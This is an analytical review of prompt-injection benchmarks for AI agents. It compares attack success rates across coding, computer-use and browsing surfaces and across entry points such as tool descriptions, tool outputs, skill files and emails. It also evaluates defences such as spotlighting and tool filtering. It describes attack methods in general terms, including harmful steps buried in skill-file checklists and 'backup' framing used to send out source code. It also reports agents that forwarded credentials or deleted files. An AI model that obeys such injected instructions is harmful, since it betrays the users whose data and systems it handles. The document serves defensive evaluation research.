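In browsing, about 11% of attempts fell back from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 and 5% to Opus 5. Attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, and 20 of those successes were against Opus 4.8. The success rate was about 17% for attempts that Opus 4.8 handled and about 0.9% for those that stayed with Fable 5.1. The fallback is a safeguard against dangerous requests from users, but here it made the product more vulnerable to third parties. It had no such effect in Gray Swan's separate benchmark, where attacks succeeded at similarly low rates whichever model answered.

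Tests meant to show customers how the whole product behaves should include the fallback. Finding out whether Fable 5.1's robustness carries over between surfaces requires results broken down by which model answered.

### Did improvements arrive on every surface together?

Comparing two versions of a model on the same test avoids some of these difficulties, because both versions face the same scenarios and attacker, even if these may be unusual. The next table gives the attempt-level ASR before and after five upgrades, with extended reasoning and without probes or auto mode. The September coding figures are for the second version of Shade.

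| Upgrade | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 0.3% to 0.0% | 28.0% to 17.8% | 6.40% to 0.29% |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 18.3% to 0.0% | 41.8% to 12.0% | 20.45% to 0.24% |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 2.34% to 7.03% | 0.46% to 7.14% | 40.0% to 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 7.03% to 0.56% | 7.14% to 0.54% | 31.5% to 3.70% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 9.70% to 9.26% | 2.50% to 0.07% | 6.04% to 2.64% |

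The upgrade from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came closest to improving all three surfaces evenly. The rate fell to about a thirteenth in coding and computer use, and to about a ninth in browsing. Both upgrades to the 4.6 models also lowered the rate on all three surfaces, but by very different proportions. For example, Opus 4.6 cut it by 95% in browsing and 36% in computer use. The coding rate barely changed from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but Opus 4.8 was answering nearly all the requests for both.

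Opus 4.8 had a higher attempt-level ASR than Opus 4.7 on two surfaces, three times as high in coding and more than fifteen times as high in computer use. In coding, however, the attacker broke about as many scenarios against each model, 23 of 40 for Opus 4.8 and 24 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 is less likely to mistake harmless content for an injection and considers it a better compromise between robustness and usefulness. It doesn't report a benign success rate alongside these tests, so readers can't judge how much usefulness the model gained in exchange for the lost robustness.

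Opus 4.8's apparent gain in browsing may come from the choice of attacks. The red-teamers developed them against Opus 4.7, and attacks made for one model often work less well on another. Opus 4.8 could therefore have done better than Opus 4.7 on this test even if developing new attacks against it is no harder.

The same doubt applies to Opus 5, which faced coding attacks developed on earlier models, and the third attacker's results strengthen it. Anthropic confirms that some attacks in that test succeeded against Opus 5 itself, but does not say how often Opus 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. If it again fell back on 57% of requests and every attack on those requests succeeded, about 79% of the attacks on the requests Opus 5 answered itself would still have had to succeed to reach the overall rate of 90.93%. The large improvement in coding therefore seems to have been mostly against one particular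 attacker.

Simultaneous gains also do not show that robustness carried over from one surface to another. A developer can train a model against attacks on several surfaces at once, and the scores would then all rise even if nothing the model learned in coding helped it in browsing.

### Extended reasoning helps in coding and hurts in browsing

In a small experiment reported in its cards, Anthropic also tested several models with extended reasoning on and off, against the same attacker and in the same scenarios. This holds more constant than comparing model versions does. If robustness were a single property of the model, reasoning should help or hurt in roughly the same way on every surface.

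Turning reasoning on cut Opus 4.8's coding rate from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised its browsing rate from 17.8% to 31.5% and its computer-use rate slightly, from 6.21% to 7.14%. Reasoning also reduced Sonnet 4.5's coding rate, from 31.6% to 18.3%, but more than doubled its computer-use rate, from 19.0% to 41.8%.

The effect of reasoning was different again for Opus 4.6. In tool calling, Gray Swan broke 21.7% of scenarios within 100 attempts when reasoning was on and 14.8% when it was off. In computer use and browsing, reasoning slightly lowered the share of attack attempts that succeeded. Anthropic could not investigate the tool-calling result because it had no access to Gray Swan's scenarios or the model's responses, and it did not treat the result as evidence of a general decline in robustness.

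In a corrected test, Opus 5's computer-use rate was 3.57% with reasoning off and 0.18% with it on. The original July results had seemed to show that reasoning made little difference to Opus 5 on any surface, but Anthropic later reported that Gray Swan's coding and computer-use runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed. The error did not affect the results for the previous-generation models Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

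These results are some of the best evidence in the system cards against treating robustness as one general quality. Each comparison is within one surface, so the browser and coding tests don't need to be equally difficult. The attackers and scenarios still differ between surfaces, so the opposite effects could come from the kinds of attack each test uses. Even so, a developer who tested only coding would have concluded that extended reasoning made Opus 4.8 safer, which was not true for browsing.

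### Four models on three surfaces

The July card also makes it possible to compare rankings. These are the attempt-level rates for four models with extended reasoning and no safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Opus 4.8 had the highest rate on every surface, but the order of the other three models changed. Sonnet 5 was the most robust in coding and browsing, and Opus 5 was the most robust in computer use. Some of this change in order may be chance, because the three newer models have similar coding rates and the computer use test has only 14 scenarios.

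Mythos 5 was nearly as robust as Sonnet 5 in coding. But its rate in browsing was 66 times its rate in coding, while Sonnet 5's was three times as high. A harder browser test would raise both models' rates, but it wouldn't by itself explain why Mythos 5's rose so much more. On these tests, a low rate in coding and computer use did not predict a low rate in browsing.

A later result makes the gap between browsing and coding look smaller. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5, the general-release form of Mythos 5, on 110 browser environments and reported a rate of 6.04%. Anthropic did not explain the fall from 29.7%. Removing 19 of the original 129 environments could not account for all of it, because Mythos 5 had failed in 71 and at least 52 of those would have remained, whereas Fable 5 failed in only 18. The 6.04% rate is still more than ten times Mythos 5's July coding rate, but Sonnet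 5 had almost the same rate in browsing as in coding in September.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the surface, because the tasks, attackers and number of attempts also differed. The browser attacks were aimed at Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5 may have shared more of that model's weaknesses than Sonnet 5 did, in which case its result would reflect attack transfer more than browsing itself. The data support the claim that a good score on Anthropic's coding test does not guarantee one on its browser test, but they cannot establish how much of the difference comes from the surface.

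### What the pooled Gray Swan score hides

Anthropic also reports results from a benchmark that Gray Swan runs on models from several companies. The benchmark grew out of the public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, and its July version has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool calling. Gray Swan chose 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, then estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed within one, ten or 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the chance was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, the lowest of any model in the comparison.

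The card for Opus 5 does not break down the pooled score of 2.0% by surface. The rate could be 2% on all three surfaces or, if computer use made up a fifth of the scenarios, 10% in computer use and zero in the other two. The score also excludes browsing, where Opus 5 had its highest rate in Anthropic's own tests.

Anthropic gave a partial breakdown in September, after Gray Swan had expanded the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Within 15 attempts, Fable 5.1's pooled rate was 1.0%, with 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool calling. If the pooled rate is an average over scenarios, computer use made up only about a fifth to a quarter of them. With equal numbers of scenarios on each surface, the same rates would average about 1.5%. For a buyer who wants an agent to operate a desktop, the 4.1% is more relevant than the pooled rate.

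The score also changes with the benchmark. Opus 5's score went from 2.0% to 4.8% between July and September. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks, and the test now included fallbacks to Opus 4.8, so the change does not mean the model got worse.

An earlier Gray Swan test covered only tool calling, with 19 scenarios and up to 100 attempts. The attack success rate with extended reasoning was 15.9% for Sonnet 4.6 and 9.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since retired the test because its models scored too well for the test to distinguish between them.

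A week-long contest that Anthropic and Gray Swan held for Opus 4.8 could have provided a much fairer comparison of surfaces. It had four scenarios each in tool calling, coding and browsing. The same pool of human attackers worked on all of them under the same rules, without knowing which models they were attacking. But Anthropic published only one combined rate per model, so readers cannot compare the surfaces.

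### OpenAI and Google models

Anthropic tests coding, computer use and browsing separately only for Claude models. Its cards rely on the pooled tests for OpenAI and Google models, and those tests do not show whether a model such as GPT-5.6 is equally robust in coding and computer use.

In the July benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest attack success rate of OpenAI's models, at 20.0% within 15 attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 20.8%, and two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, scored 30.4% and 43.9%. The lowest rate outside Anthropic was 16.5% in July, for Meta's Muse Spark, and 9.2% in September, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the other companies' models scored between 24% and 53% in September.

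Gray Swan tested the companies' models under different conditions, so these numbers are not a clean ranking. It tested Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, and the others through their public services, which may have had additional protections. That difference would tend to favour Anthropic's competitors, so it does not explain Claude's lead.

The choice of attacks could have the opposite effect. Gray Swan took them from competitions targeting particular models, and those models tend to do worse because people tailored the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore warned in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was not directly comparable, and in September it left out the models that had been targets. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but a model that resembles one of the targets may still share some of its weaknesses.

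The mix of surfaces also affects comparisons between companies' models. Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in computer use. Without computer use, Fable 5.1's score would have fallen from 1.0% to 0.3% or less. The mix alone is unlikely to explain Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol (2.0% to 20.0%), but most of that lead could come from a single surface.

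## Does the same injected text work equally well wherever it enters the agent?

Anthropic's tests change too much at once to isolate the effect of the surface. Sakib and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on a single surface, tool calling, moving the same hostile text from one entry point to another. They found that a model's robustness at one entry point poorly predicted its robustness at the other.

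This is evidence that, within tool calling, robustness depends on where the injected text enters. The agents did the same tasks with the same tools throughout, so it is not evidence that robustness also depends on the surface. Only tests on both surfaces can show whether a model that resists injection while browsing also resists it while coding.

### Moving one text between two entry points

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created four simulated workplaces, called suites, for testing tool-calling agents.

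| Suite | An ordinary task | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Count the day's appointments | 24 | 40 | 6 |
| Slack | Invite a colleague to the team chat | 11 | 21 | 5 |
| Travel | Reserve the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | 28 | 20 | 7 |
| Banking | Pay a bill described in a file | 11 | 16 | 9 |

Pairing every user task with every attacker's goal in the same suite gives 629 test cases. After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated workplace, such as whether money has left the account, so the score does not depend on a language model's judgement. The attacker's text appears in data that the agent's tools return, such as an email or a web page.

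Sakib and colleagues reused these suites but gave the agent a tool that the attacker controls. They added the hostile text either to the tool's output or to its description, and kept everything else the same. They tested 13 models from six companies, making 3,415 attempts at each entry point, or 6,830 in total. All their attack success rates are per attempt.

A tool's description reaches the model whether or not the agent calls the tool, but its output reaches the model only if the agent does. The two conditions therefore differ in how often the model receives the injected text, even when the text is identical. Sakib and colleagues do not report how often each model called the attacker's tool, so a low attack success rate on tool outputs could mean that the model received the text and did not follow it, or that it never received the text.

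The wording may also suit one place better than the other. All the main tests used one template, which presented the attacker's goal as a requirement for using the tool correctly. Such a requirement fits more naturally in a tool's description than in its output. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the original AgentDojo attacks sat inside realistic content, which disguised them better. Sakib and colleagues instead added theirs to the end of the tool's response. That is not necessarily a weak position, since text near the end of a response worked best when Debenedetti and colleagues attacked GPT-4o.

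### Thirteen models, two rankings

The table gives each model's attack success rate, averaged over the published results for the four suites. The models appear in order of their robustness to text in tool outputs.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% |
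| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |

Gemini-3-Flash would look much more robust than GPT-4.1 to a buyer who tested only tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 would lead by an even wider margin if the buyer tested only descriptions. None of the 403 attempts through tool outputs succeeded against GPT-5.4, while attacks through descriptions succeeded 18.1% of the time in banking, 28.6% in Slack, 30.4% in workspace and 40.5% in travel.

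The 13 models form 78 pairs, and in 35 of them (44.9%) the model that is more robust to text injected in tool outputs is less robust to text injected in descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, each pair would be as likely to swap order as to keep it, so about 39 pairs would swap, with a typical range of 31 to 47. The observed 35 falls within that range, so how these models rank on tool outputs is almost no help in predicting how they rank on descriptions.

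The share of pairs that change order ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in workspace. Gemini-3-Flash, which ranks second on outputs and last on descriptions, is in 11 of the 35 pairs that change order. Removing the two most unusual models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, lowers the share to 34.5% (19 of the remaining 55 pairs), so the other eleven models' rankings agree to some extent.

The average failure rate was not much higher for outputs (37.5%) than for descriptions (31.5%), but the effect of the entry point differed between models. Sakib and colleagues checked this by fitting two statistical models to all 6,830 attempts. One assumed that changing the entry point shifts every AI model's chance of failure in the same way, and the other let the shift vary by AI model. The second fit far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036, where about 21 would have been significant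 at the usual 5% level. The test overstates the certainty because it treats attempts as independent, but the effect is far too large for that to explain it. The AI models differed even more in which attacker goals they were vulnerable to than in which entry point they were vulnerable to.

### How much a test of tool outputs misses

A developer who tests only tool outputs may underestimate a model's risk. Sakib and colleagues measured this underestimate for each model by taking the higher of the two rates in each suite, averaging these across the suites and subtracting the average rate for tool outputs. The mean underestimate was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4. Gemini-3-Flash raised the mean the most, with an underestimate of 65.8 points, followed by GPT-5.4 with 29.4. The mean for the other eleven models was 2.1 points.

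Even that small remainder may be partly noise. When two measured rates vary by chance, the higher one tends to exceed the true rate, even if the entry point makes no difference. The samples were small enough for this to matter. Five models had 403 attempts at each entry point, but the other eight had 175. Only 25 of those 175 were in the Slack suite, where one attempt changes the rate by four percentage points. The models' overall averages also come from different selections of tasks, which weakens comparisons between models more than comparisons between entry points for the same model.

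For most of these models, testing tool outputs alone would have given about the right level of risk, but the exceptions were the models that looked safest on that test. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash were under 10% on tool outputs, and both were far above 10% on descriptions. With a 20% limit, Ministral-3B would also pass on tool outputs, and it is the only one of the three that stays under 20% on descriptions too. Ministral-3B is a small model, so its low rates may partly reflect limited capability. Debenedetti and colleagues found that less capable models were often harder to attack, probably because they failed to complete the attacker's task even after an injection had worked.

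How much the results on tool descriptions matter also depends on who can write those descriptions. Anyone can email an agent's user, but to inject text into a tool description, an attacker has to publish a tool that the user installs or take over an existing one. A company whose agents use only tools written in-house is much less exposed to such attacks than one that lets employees add tools from the internet.

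### Can the weaker entry point be predicted?

If each model had a consistently weaker entry point, a tester could find it once and then concentrate on it. Sakib and colleagues tested for this by leaving out one suite at a time. For each model, they identified the entry point with the higher attack success rate in three suites, then checked whether it also had the higher rate in the fourth. It did in 76.9% of the 52 cases.

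Always guessing "tool output" would have been right in 65.4% of cases, so the predictions' accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Repeating the calculation with the published rates shows that the predictions were right in 31 of 32 cases for eight models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash, but in only 9 of 20 for the other five. For Qwen3-32B, one of those five, they were wrong all four times.

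Attacks at the predicted entry point succeeded 44.0% of the time on average, compared with 37.5% for attacks through tool outputs alone. A tester who always knew the weaker entry point would have reached 46.5%. The 6.6-point gain from following the predictions is uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 18.2) and comes entirely from GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. For the other eleven models taken together, following the predictions gave a success rate about one point lower than always attacking through tool outputs.

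Predictions based on other companies' models failed altogether, giving a success rate of 30.5%. Trying a few attacks at both entry points worked better. With five task pairs to choose from, testers would have reached 44.1%.

A model's weaker entry point can also change with the test. Sakib and colleagues repeated the experiment outside AgentDojo with four simple scenarios, such as redirecting a payment. Gemini-3-Flash failed every time when the injected text was in tool descriptions and never when it was in tool outputs, and GPT-4.1 again did worse with outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been much more vulnerable to tool outputs in AgentDojo, failed 75% of the time with descriptions and 25% with outputs. These results are a reason for caution about generalising, but the rates aren't reliable estimates, because there were only four scenarios and the five repeats of each used settings that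 make a model's answers nearly identical.

### The same models with different attacks

The direction of the effect changes again in *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), which tested ten open-weight models. Nine were more vulnerable to injected text in tool descriptions than in tool outputs. Among the five models whose developers advertise tool use as a main goal of training, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time through descriptions and 6.7% through outputs. For the other five, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%.

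Three of these models also appear in Sakib and colleagues' experiment, where all three were more vulnerable through outputs than through descriptions, the opposite of the result here.

| Model | Output, Sakib and colleagues | Description, Sakib and colleagues | Output, Syed and Yasaei | Description, Syed and Yasaei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 1.4% | 53.3% |
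| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 8.3% | 62.0% |

Differences in the attacks probably explain much of this reversal. Syed and Yasaei used 50 attack cases for descriptions and 24 others for outputs, with different wording and goals, although they describe their comparison as the same payload in two places. Their result could therefore mean that the attacks on descriptions were better written. At the least, whether Llama-3.3-70B and the other two models are more vulnerable through tool outputs depends partly on the attack.

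The rankings differ here about as much as in the AgentDojo experiment, and 22 of 45 pairs of models change order between descriptions and outputs. Syed and Yasaei also compared their results for descriptions with the same models' results on MCPTox, an independent test of poisoned descriptions taken from real tools. The rank correlation was 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between Sakib and colleagues' two entry points, it is about 0.10. This suggests that rankings are more consistent between two tests of the same entry point than between two entry points, although with only ten models the interval around 0.62 runs from 0.05 to 0.87.

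Another of their experiments made a properly matched comparison by keeping the poisoned description word for word but presenting it as a catalogue entry for a tool the model could not call. The attack's success rate fell from 53.3% to 25.5% for the models trained for tool use and from 46.1% to 26.3% for the others. The text was in much the same place both times, so its effect depends on whether it belongs to a working tool as well as on where it appears.

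They also put identical instructions in the user's message, with the same tools available. Models followed them there more often than when they arrived through tools, as they should, since users are entitled to give instructions. The difference was 35.8 points for the general models but only 11.6 for those trained for tool use. Training a model to use tools may make it too likely to follow instructions that arrive through them, but this is far from certain, because each group had only five models and results varied widely within the groups.

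### Defences that protect one entry point

If a model's robustness depends on the entry point, the benefit of a defence may too. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences from AgentDojo on three models in the banking suite. One repeats the user's request after every tool call. Another, called spotlighting, puts markers around tool outputs and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. The third is a filter that withholds tools the task doesn't seem to need.

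| Defence | Attacks through outputs | Attacks through descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut successful attacks through outputs by more than 40% but did not reduce those through descriptions. A developer who measured only outputs would have reported a clear improvement, even though more than half of attacks through descriptions still succeeded. Spotlighting barely helped with either. The paper's introduction says that spotlighting substantially reduces attacks through outputs, but their success rate fell only from 18.1% to 17.4%.

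The filter stopped every attack because it removed poisoned descriptions before the model could read them. It also removed tools that the agent needed, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. The size of this loss depends on how the filter chooses tools. Debenedetti and colleagues' original version reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5% without such a loss. But they pointed out that even a better filter cannot rule out attacks that need only the tools required for the user's task, which was the case in 17% of their tests.

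### A personal assistant with three entry points

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, found much more agreement between entry points. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, write email, run code and fetch web pages. Their 120 test cases cover five lines of work, including finance, healthcare and law. The hostile text came from a skill file (instructions for carrying out a kind of task), an email that seemed to come from a colleague, or a web page, with 40 cases for each. They ran each case three times and counted the majority outcome.

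| Model | Harness | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |

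In OpenClaw, the five models ranked in the same order of robustness at all three entry points. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly only once in 120 times, so this is unlikely to be luck. But the level of robustness did not carry over. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded nearly three times as often through skill files as through web pages.

The difference from Sakib and colleagues' result may come from the attacks. Wei and colleagues wrote separate attacks for each entry point and revised them until they worked well there. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it means the entry points weren't compared using the same attacks. Skill files may look more dangerous than web pages because assistants trust them more, as Wei and colleagues suggest, or because the attacks written for them were stronger. This objection applies less to the stable ranking of models,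 because all five faced the same attacks at any given entry point. But the stability may not extend to other models, since only five were tested and a few of the 13 in AgentDojo had very unusual profiles.

Some of Sonnet 4.6's robustness held at every entry point. It never forwarded credentials to an unauthorised address or deleted the user's files, whether the instruction came from a skill file, an email or a web page. GPT-5.1 did these things in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases. There were only about 15 cases for each kind of harm, but the results suggest that refusal to take a particular action can carry over between entry points better than the ability to notice hostile text. Sonnet 4.6 was much less robust to attacks that aimed to leak data in the course of ordinary work, 65% of which succeeded.

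Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other harnesses: Nanobot, a lighter assistant with similar tools, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with extra restrictions on files and network access. In Nanobot, email replaced skill files as the weakest entry point, and in NemoClaw the two were equally weak. They conclude that safety is a property of the model and harness together, but their evidence is thin. The percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw fit 24 cases per entry point rather than 40, so these harnesses may have been tested on a different selection of attacks. With 24 cases, email attacks in Nanobot would have succeeded only three more times than skill-file attacks, and Wei and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They tested no other model in these two harnesses, so their results don't show whether the five models would rank the same in a different harness.

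## Does a model that resists injection while browsing also resist it while coding?

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both in a web browser and as coding agents, whereas Sakib and colleagues varied the location of the hostile text on a single surface. In the main browser results, no attack succeeded against either model. In coding, the best attack succeeded every time against Sonnet 4.6 and 79% of the time against GPT-5.4.

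A low attack success rate in browsing therefore doesn't guarantee a low one in coding. Saban also concludes that developers have hardened their models for browsing and largely neglected coding, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.6 was safer in coding than in browsing. All rates below are per attempt unless stated otherwise.

### No successes in 140 browser runs

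Saban built eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an HR portal, and wrote 56 attacks by hand. The attacks were pop-ups, hidden text, notices on the page, and altered buttons or form labels. A program checked whether the agent had followed the attack, for example by typing planted data or opening a planted address. Most of the benchmark's 793 runs used older models. The figure of 0 in 140 comes from the following runs.

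| Browser test | Sonnet 4.6 runs | GPT-5.4 runs | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack from each of eight categories | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Altered page elements | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Four different system prompts | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitations of published attacks | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 82 | 58 | 0 |

The first row appears to include two runs per model with no attack, which would leave 136 attacks. Saban also excluded a banking task, on which each model failed once, because its answer key was out of date. A notice on the page claimed that the task was already complete, and the agent stopped without reporting the balance. The outdated key doesn't affect whether the agent obeyed the notice. With the task included, attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 runs, or 1.3%.

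The benchmark has 24 multi-step tasks, but the first and last rows of the table each cover only two. GPT-5.4 ran out of steps in all ten of its email runs in the last row, so those runs are weaker evidence of robustness than runs in which it finished the task.

The test of four system prompts is more informative. One prompt gave no safety guidance, one told the agent to follow any instructions or notices on the page, and two warned it about page content. Sonnet 4.6 completed its task and resisted the attack in all 24 runs. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training rather than from a cautious system prompt. This is reasonable for Sonnet 4.6, although each prompt had only about six runs. Saban did not run the test on GPT-5.4, so the results can't show where that model's resistance comes from.

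### Stronger attacks in the browser

Handwritten attacks are a fairly weak test, as Saban acknowledges, so Saban added an automated attacker that appended random strings of word fragments to them. The attacker had five tries for each combination of task and attack, cost about $10 in total, and failed in all 100 runs.

This result adds little to the evidence. The attacker was meant to keep the strings that worked better and build on them, but its only feedback was whether an attack had succeeded. None did, so it had no basis for choosing some strings over others. Saban describes the result as both a "ceiling" and the floor for this family of attackers, but it is much closer to a floor.

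Saban also ran 50 tests from VPI-Bench, an existing benchmark in which the hostile content reaches the agent through screenshots. Pop-ups led the agent to start pursuing the attacker's goal in 1 of 30 runs, but text in emails and chat messages did so in 5 of 20. In most of these cases, the agent opened an outside website and a login page stopped it from going further, so the damage was limited. The samples are small, but 5 of 20 is a high rate for a surface that looked almost perfectly safe in the main results.

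Anthropic's later browser test is even harder to reconcile with Saban's zero. Professional red-teamers succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models Saban tested. The zero reflects how that model handled Saban's particular attacks, so it doesn't measure the model's general robustness in browsing.

Saban reached a similar view about earlier research after auditing six papers on attacking browser and computer-use agents to see whether other researchers could still reproduce the results. Most of the papers had headline success rates between 25% and 98%. None had fully released its attack text. Saban also counts four papers whose target models had been retired, but this seems too high. The audit's table lists only the model attacked in WASP as plainly unavailable, and Saban notes elsewhere that the models attacked in RedTeamCUA, another of the four, were still accessible.

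Saban attributes most of the gap between these published rates and the 0% rate in the browser to how the attacks were worded. Some of the published attacks came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for attacks that work. The program can find odd phrasings that safety training has not covered. Different models and looser scoring probably explain some of the gap too. For example, WASP's headline rate of 58.3% counts agents that began to follow the attack, even if they didn't complete it. Attackers achieved their full goal between 0% and 17% of the time, depending on the model.

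### Hostile skill files

Saban's coding attacks came in skill files. A skill might contain instructions for editing presentations or managing a Python project, and it can include scripts for the agent to run. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skill-Inject* that the harness first shows the model only the skill's name and a short description. The model opens the full file when the user's task seems to call for it.

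Users often install skills written by strangers. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) cites a check of 98,380 skills from community registries that confirmed 157 as malicious. That is fewer than two in a thousand, but even one malicious skill can harm many users if it is popular.

In Saban's coding benchmark, SkillBench, a user asks for something ordinary, such as saving and uploading recent changes to a project. The agent has loaded a skill designed to make it leak secrets or send the source code to an outsider. A language model then reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent carried out the harmful action.

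| Model | Attack method | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Harmful step within a long checklist | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Two other methods | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Sending code to the attacker as a "backup" | 79 of 100 | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | Five other methods | 148 of 240 | 62% |

Saban's average attack success rate of 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 in coding (40 of 120) is misleading because one method always worked and the other two never did. If Saban had tried only those two, the rate would have been zero in coding, as it was in browsing.

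GPT-5.4's average of 66.8% (227 of 340) is more representative, because its weakness was not confined to one method. The two models were also vulnerable to different attacks. The "backup" attack was the most effective one against GPT-5.4 but was one of the two that never worked against Sonnet 4.6.

Saban wrote 54 attack methods but reports results for only three against Sonnet 4.6 and six against GPT-5.4, calling them a representative subset. If these were among the stronger methods, the averages exaggerate how vulnerable the models are to a typical hostile skill. The best results still matter, since an attacker needs only one method that works. But a fair comparison would match the best of many coding methods with the best of many browser methods developed with as much effort.

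### Did only the surface change?

The two tests differ in at least five ways besides the surface, although Saban argues that the comparison holds the model, the type of threat, the style of harness and the date fixed, so that the surface is "the one thing that moves".

| | Browser test | Coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | Page notices and altered page elements, some imitating published attacks | Long documents that mix harmful and legitimate steps |
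| Attacker's goals | Varied, from making the agent stop early to obtaining credentials | Stealing secrets or source code |
| Normal role of the source | The agent reads a page for information | The agent loads a skill for instructions |
| Judge of success | A program that looks for planted markers | A language model that reads the transcript |
| Environment | Working imitation websites | A simulated command line with scripted responses |

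The judge is probably the least important of these. Saban relabelled a sample of the coding runs by hand and agreed with the automated judge at least 90% of the time. Errors on that scale could shift the rates somewhat, but not from 0% to 100%.

The attack text could account for much more of the gap. Saban explains the browser results by saying that a change in wording can turn an attack that never works into one that usually does. If that is true within browsing, different wording could also produce a large gap between browsing and coding, even if the models were equally robust on both.

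*SkillJect* (2026) shows how large this effect can be within coding. Openly malicious instructions in a skill file never worked on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with any of the four models tested. When an automated system hid the harmful part in a separate file and refined the text that led the agent to it, attacks succeeded 80.7% of the time on average. The success rate changed about as much as it did between Saban's two benchmarks, even though the surface and harness stayed the same.

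How suspicious an agent can be of instructions also depends on where it finds them. It can often treat any instruction on a web page as suspicious, because it visits the page to collect information. But a skill file consists of instructions, and the agent is supposed to follow most of them. Schmotz and colleagues point out that defences based on separating instructions from data therefore don't work well for skill files. The agent has to recognise which instructions are bad, and that can depend on facts it doesn't have. For example, an instruction to copy every document to a server is sensible if the user's company owns the server, but it is theft if an attacker does.

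This difference appears even within a single harness. When Wei and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw, attacks through skill files succeeded far more often than attacks through web pages. That comparison wasn't matched either, but it suggests that skill files could be riskier than web pages whether or not the agent is coding.

Saban anticipates the objection that the two tests differ because users choose to load skills, and gives three replies. First, in both tests the user is innocent and a third party is hostile. Second, companies sell both kinds of agent, and customers may take a general claim of robustness to cover both. Third, if the surfaces are so different, that is more reason to report robustness separately for each. The third reply is a good argument about how to report results, but it undermines Saban's explanation of them, because the more the tests differ, the less we can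 infer from their results about how developers trained the models.

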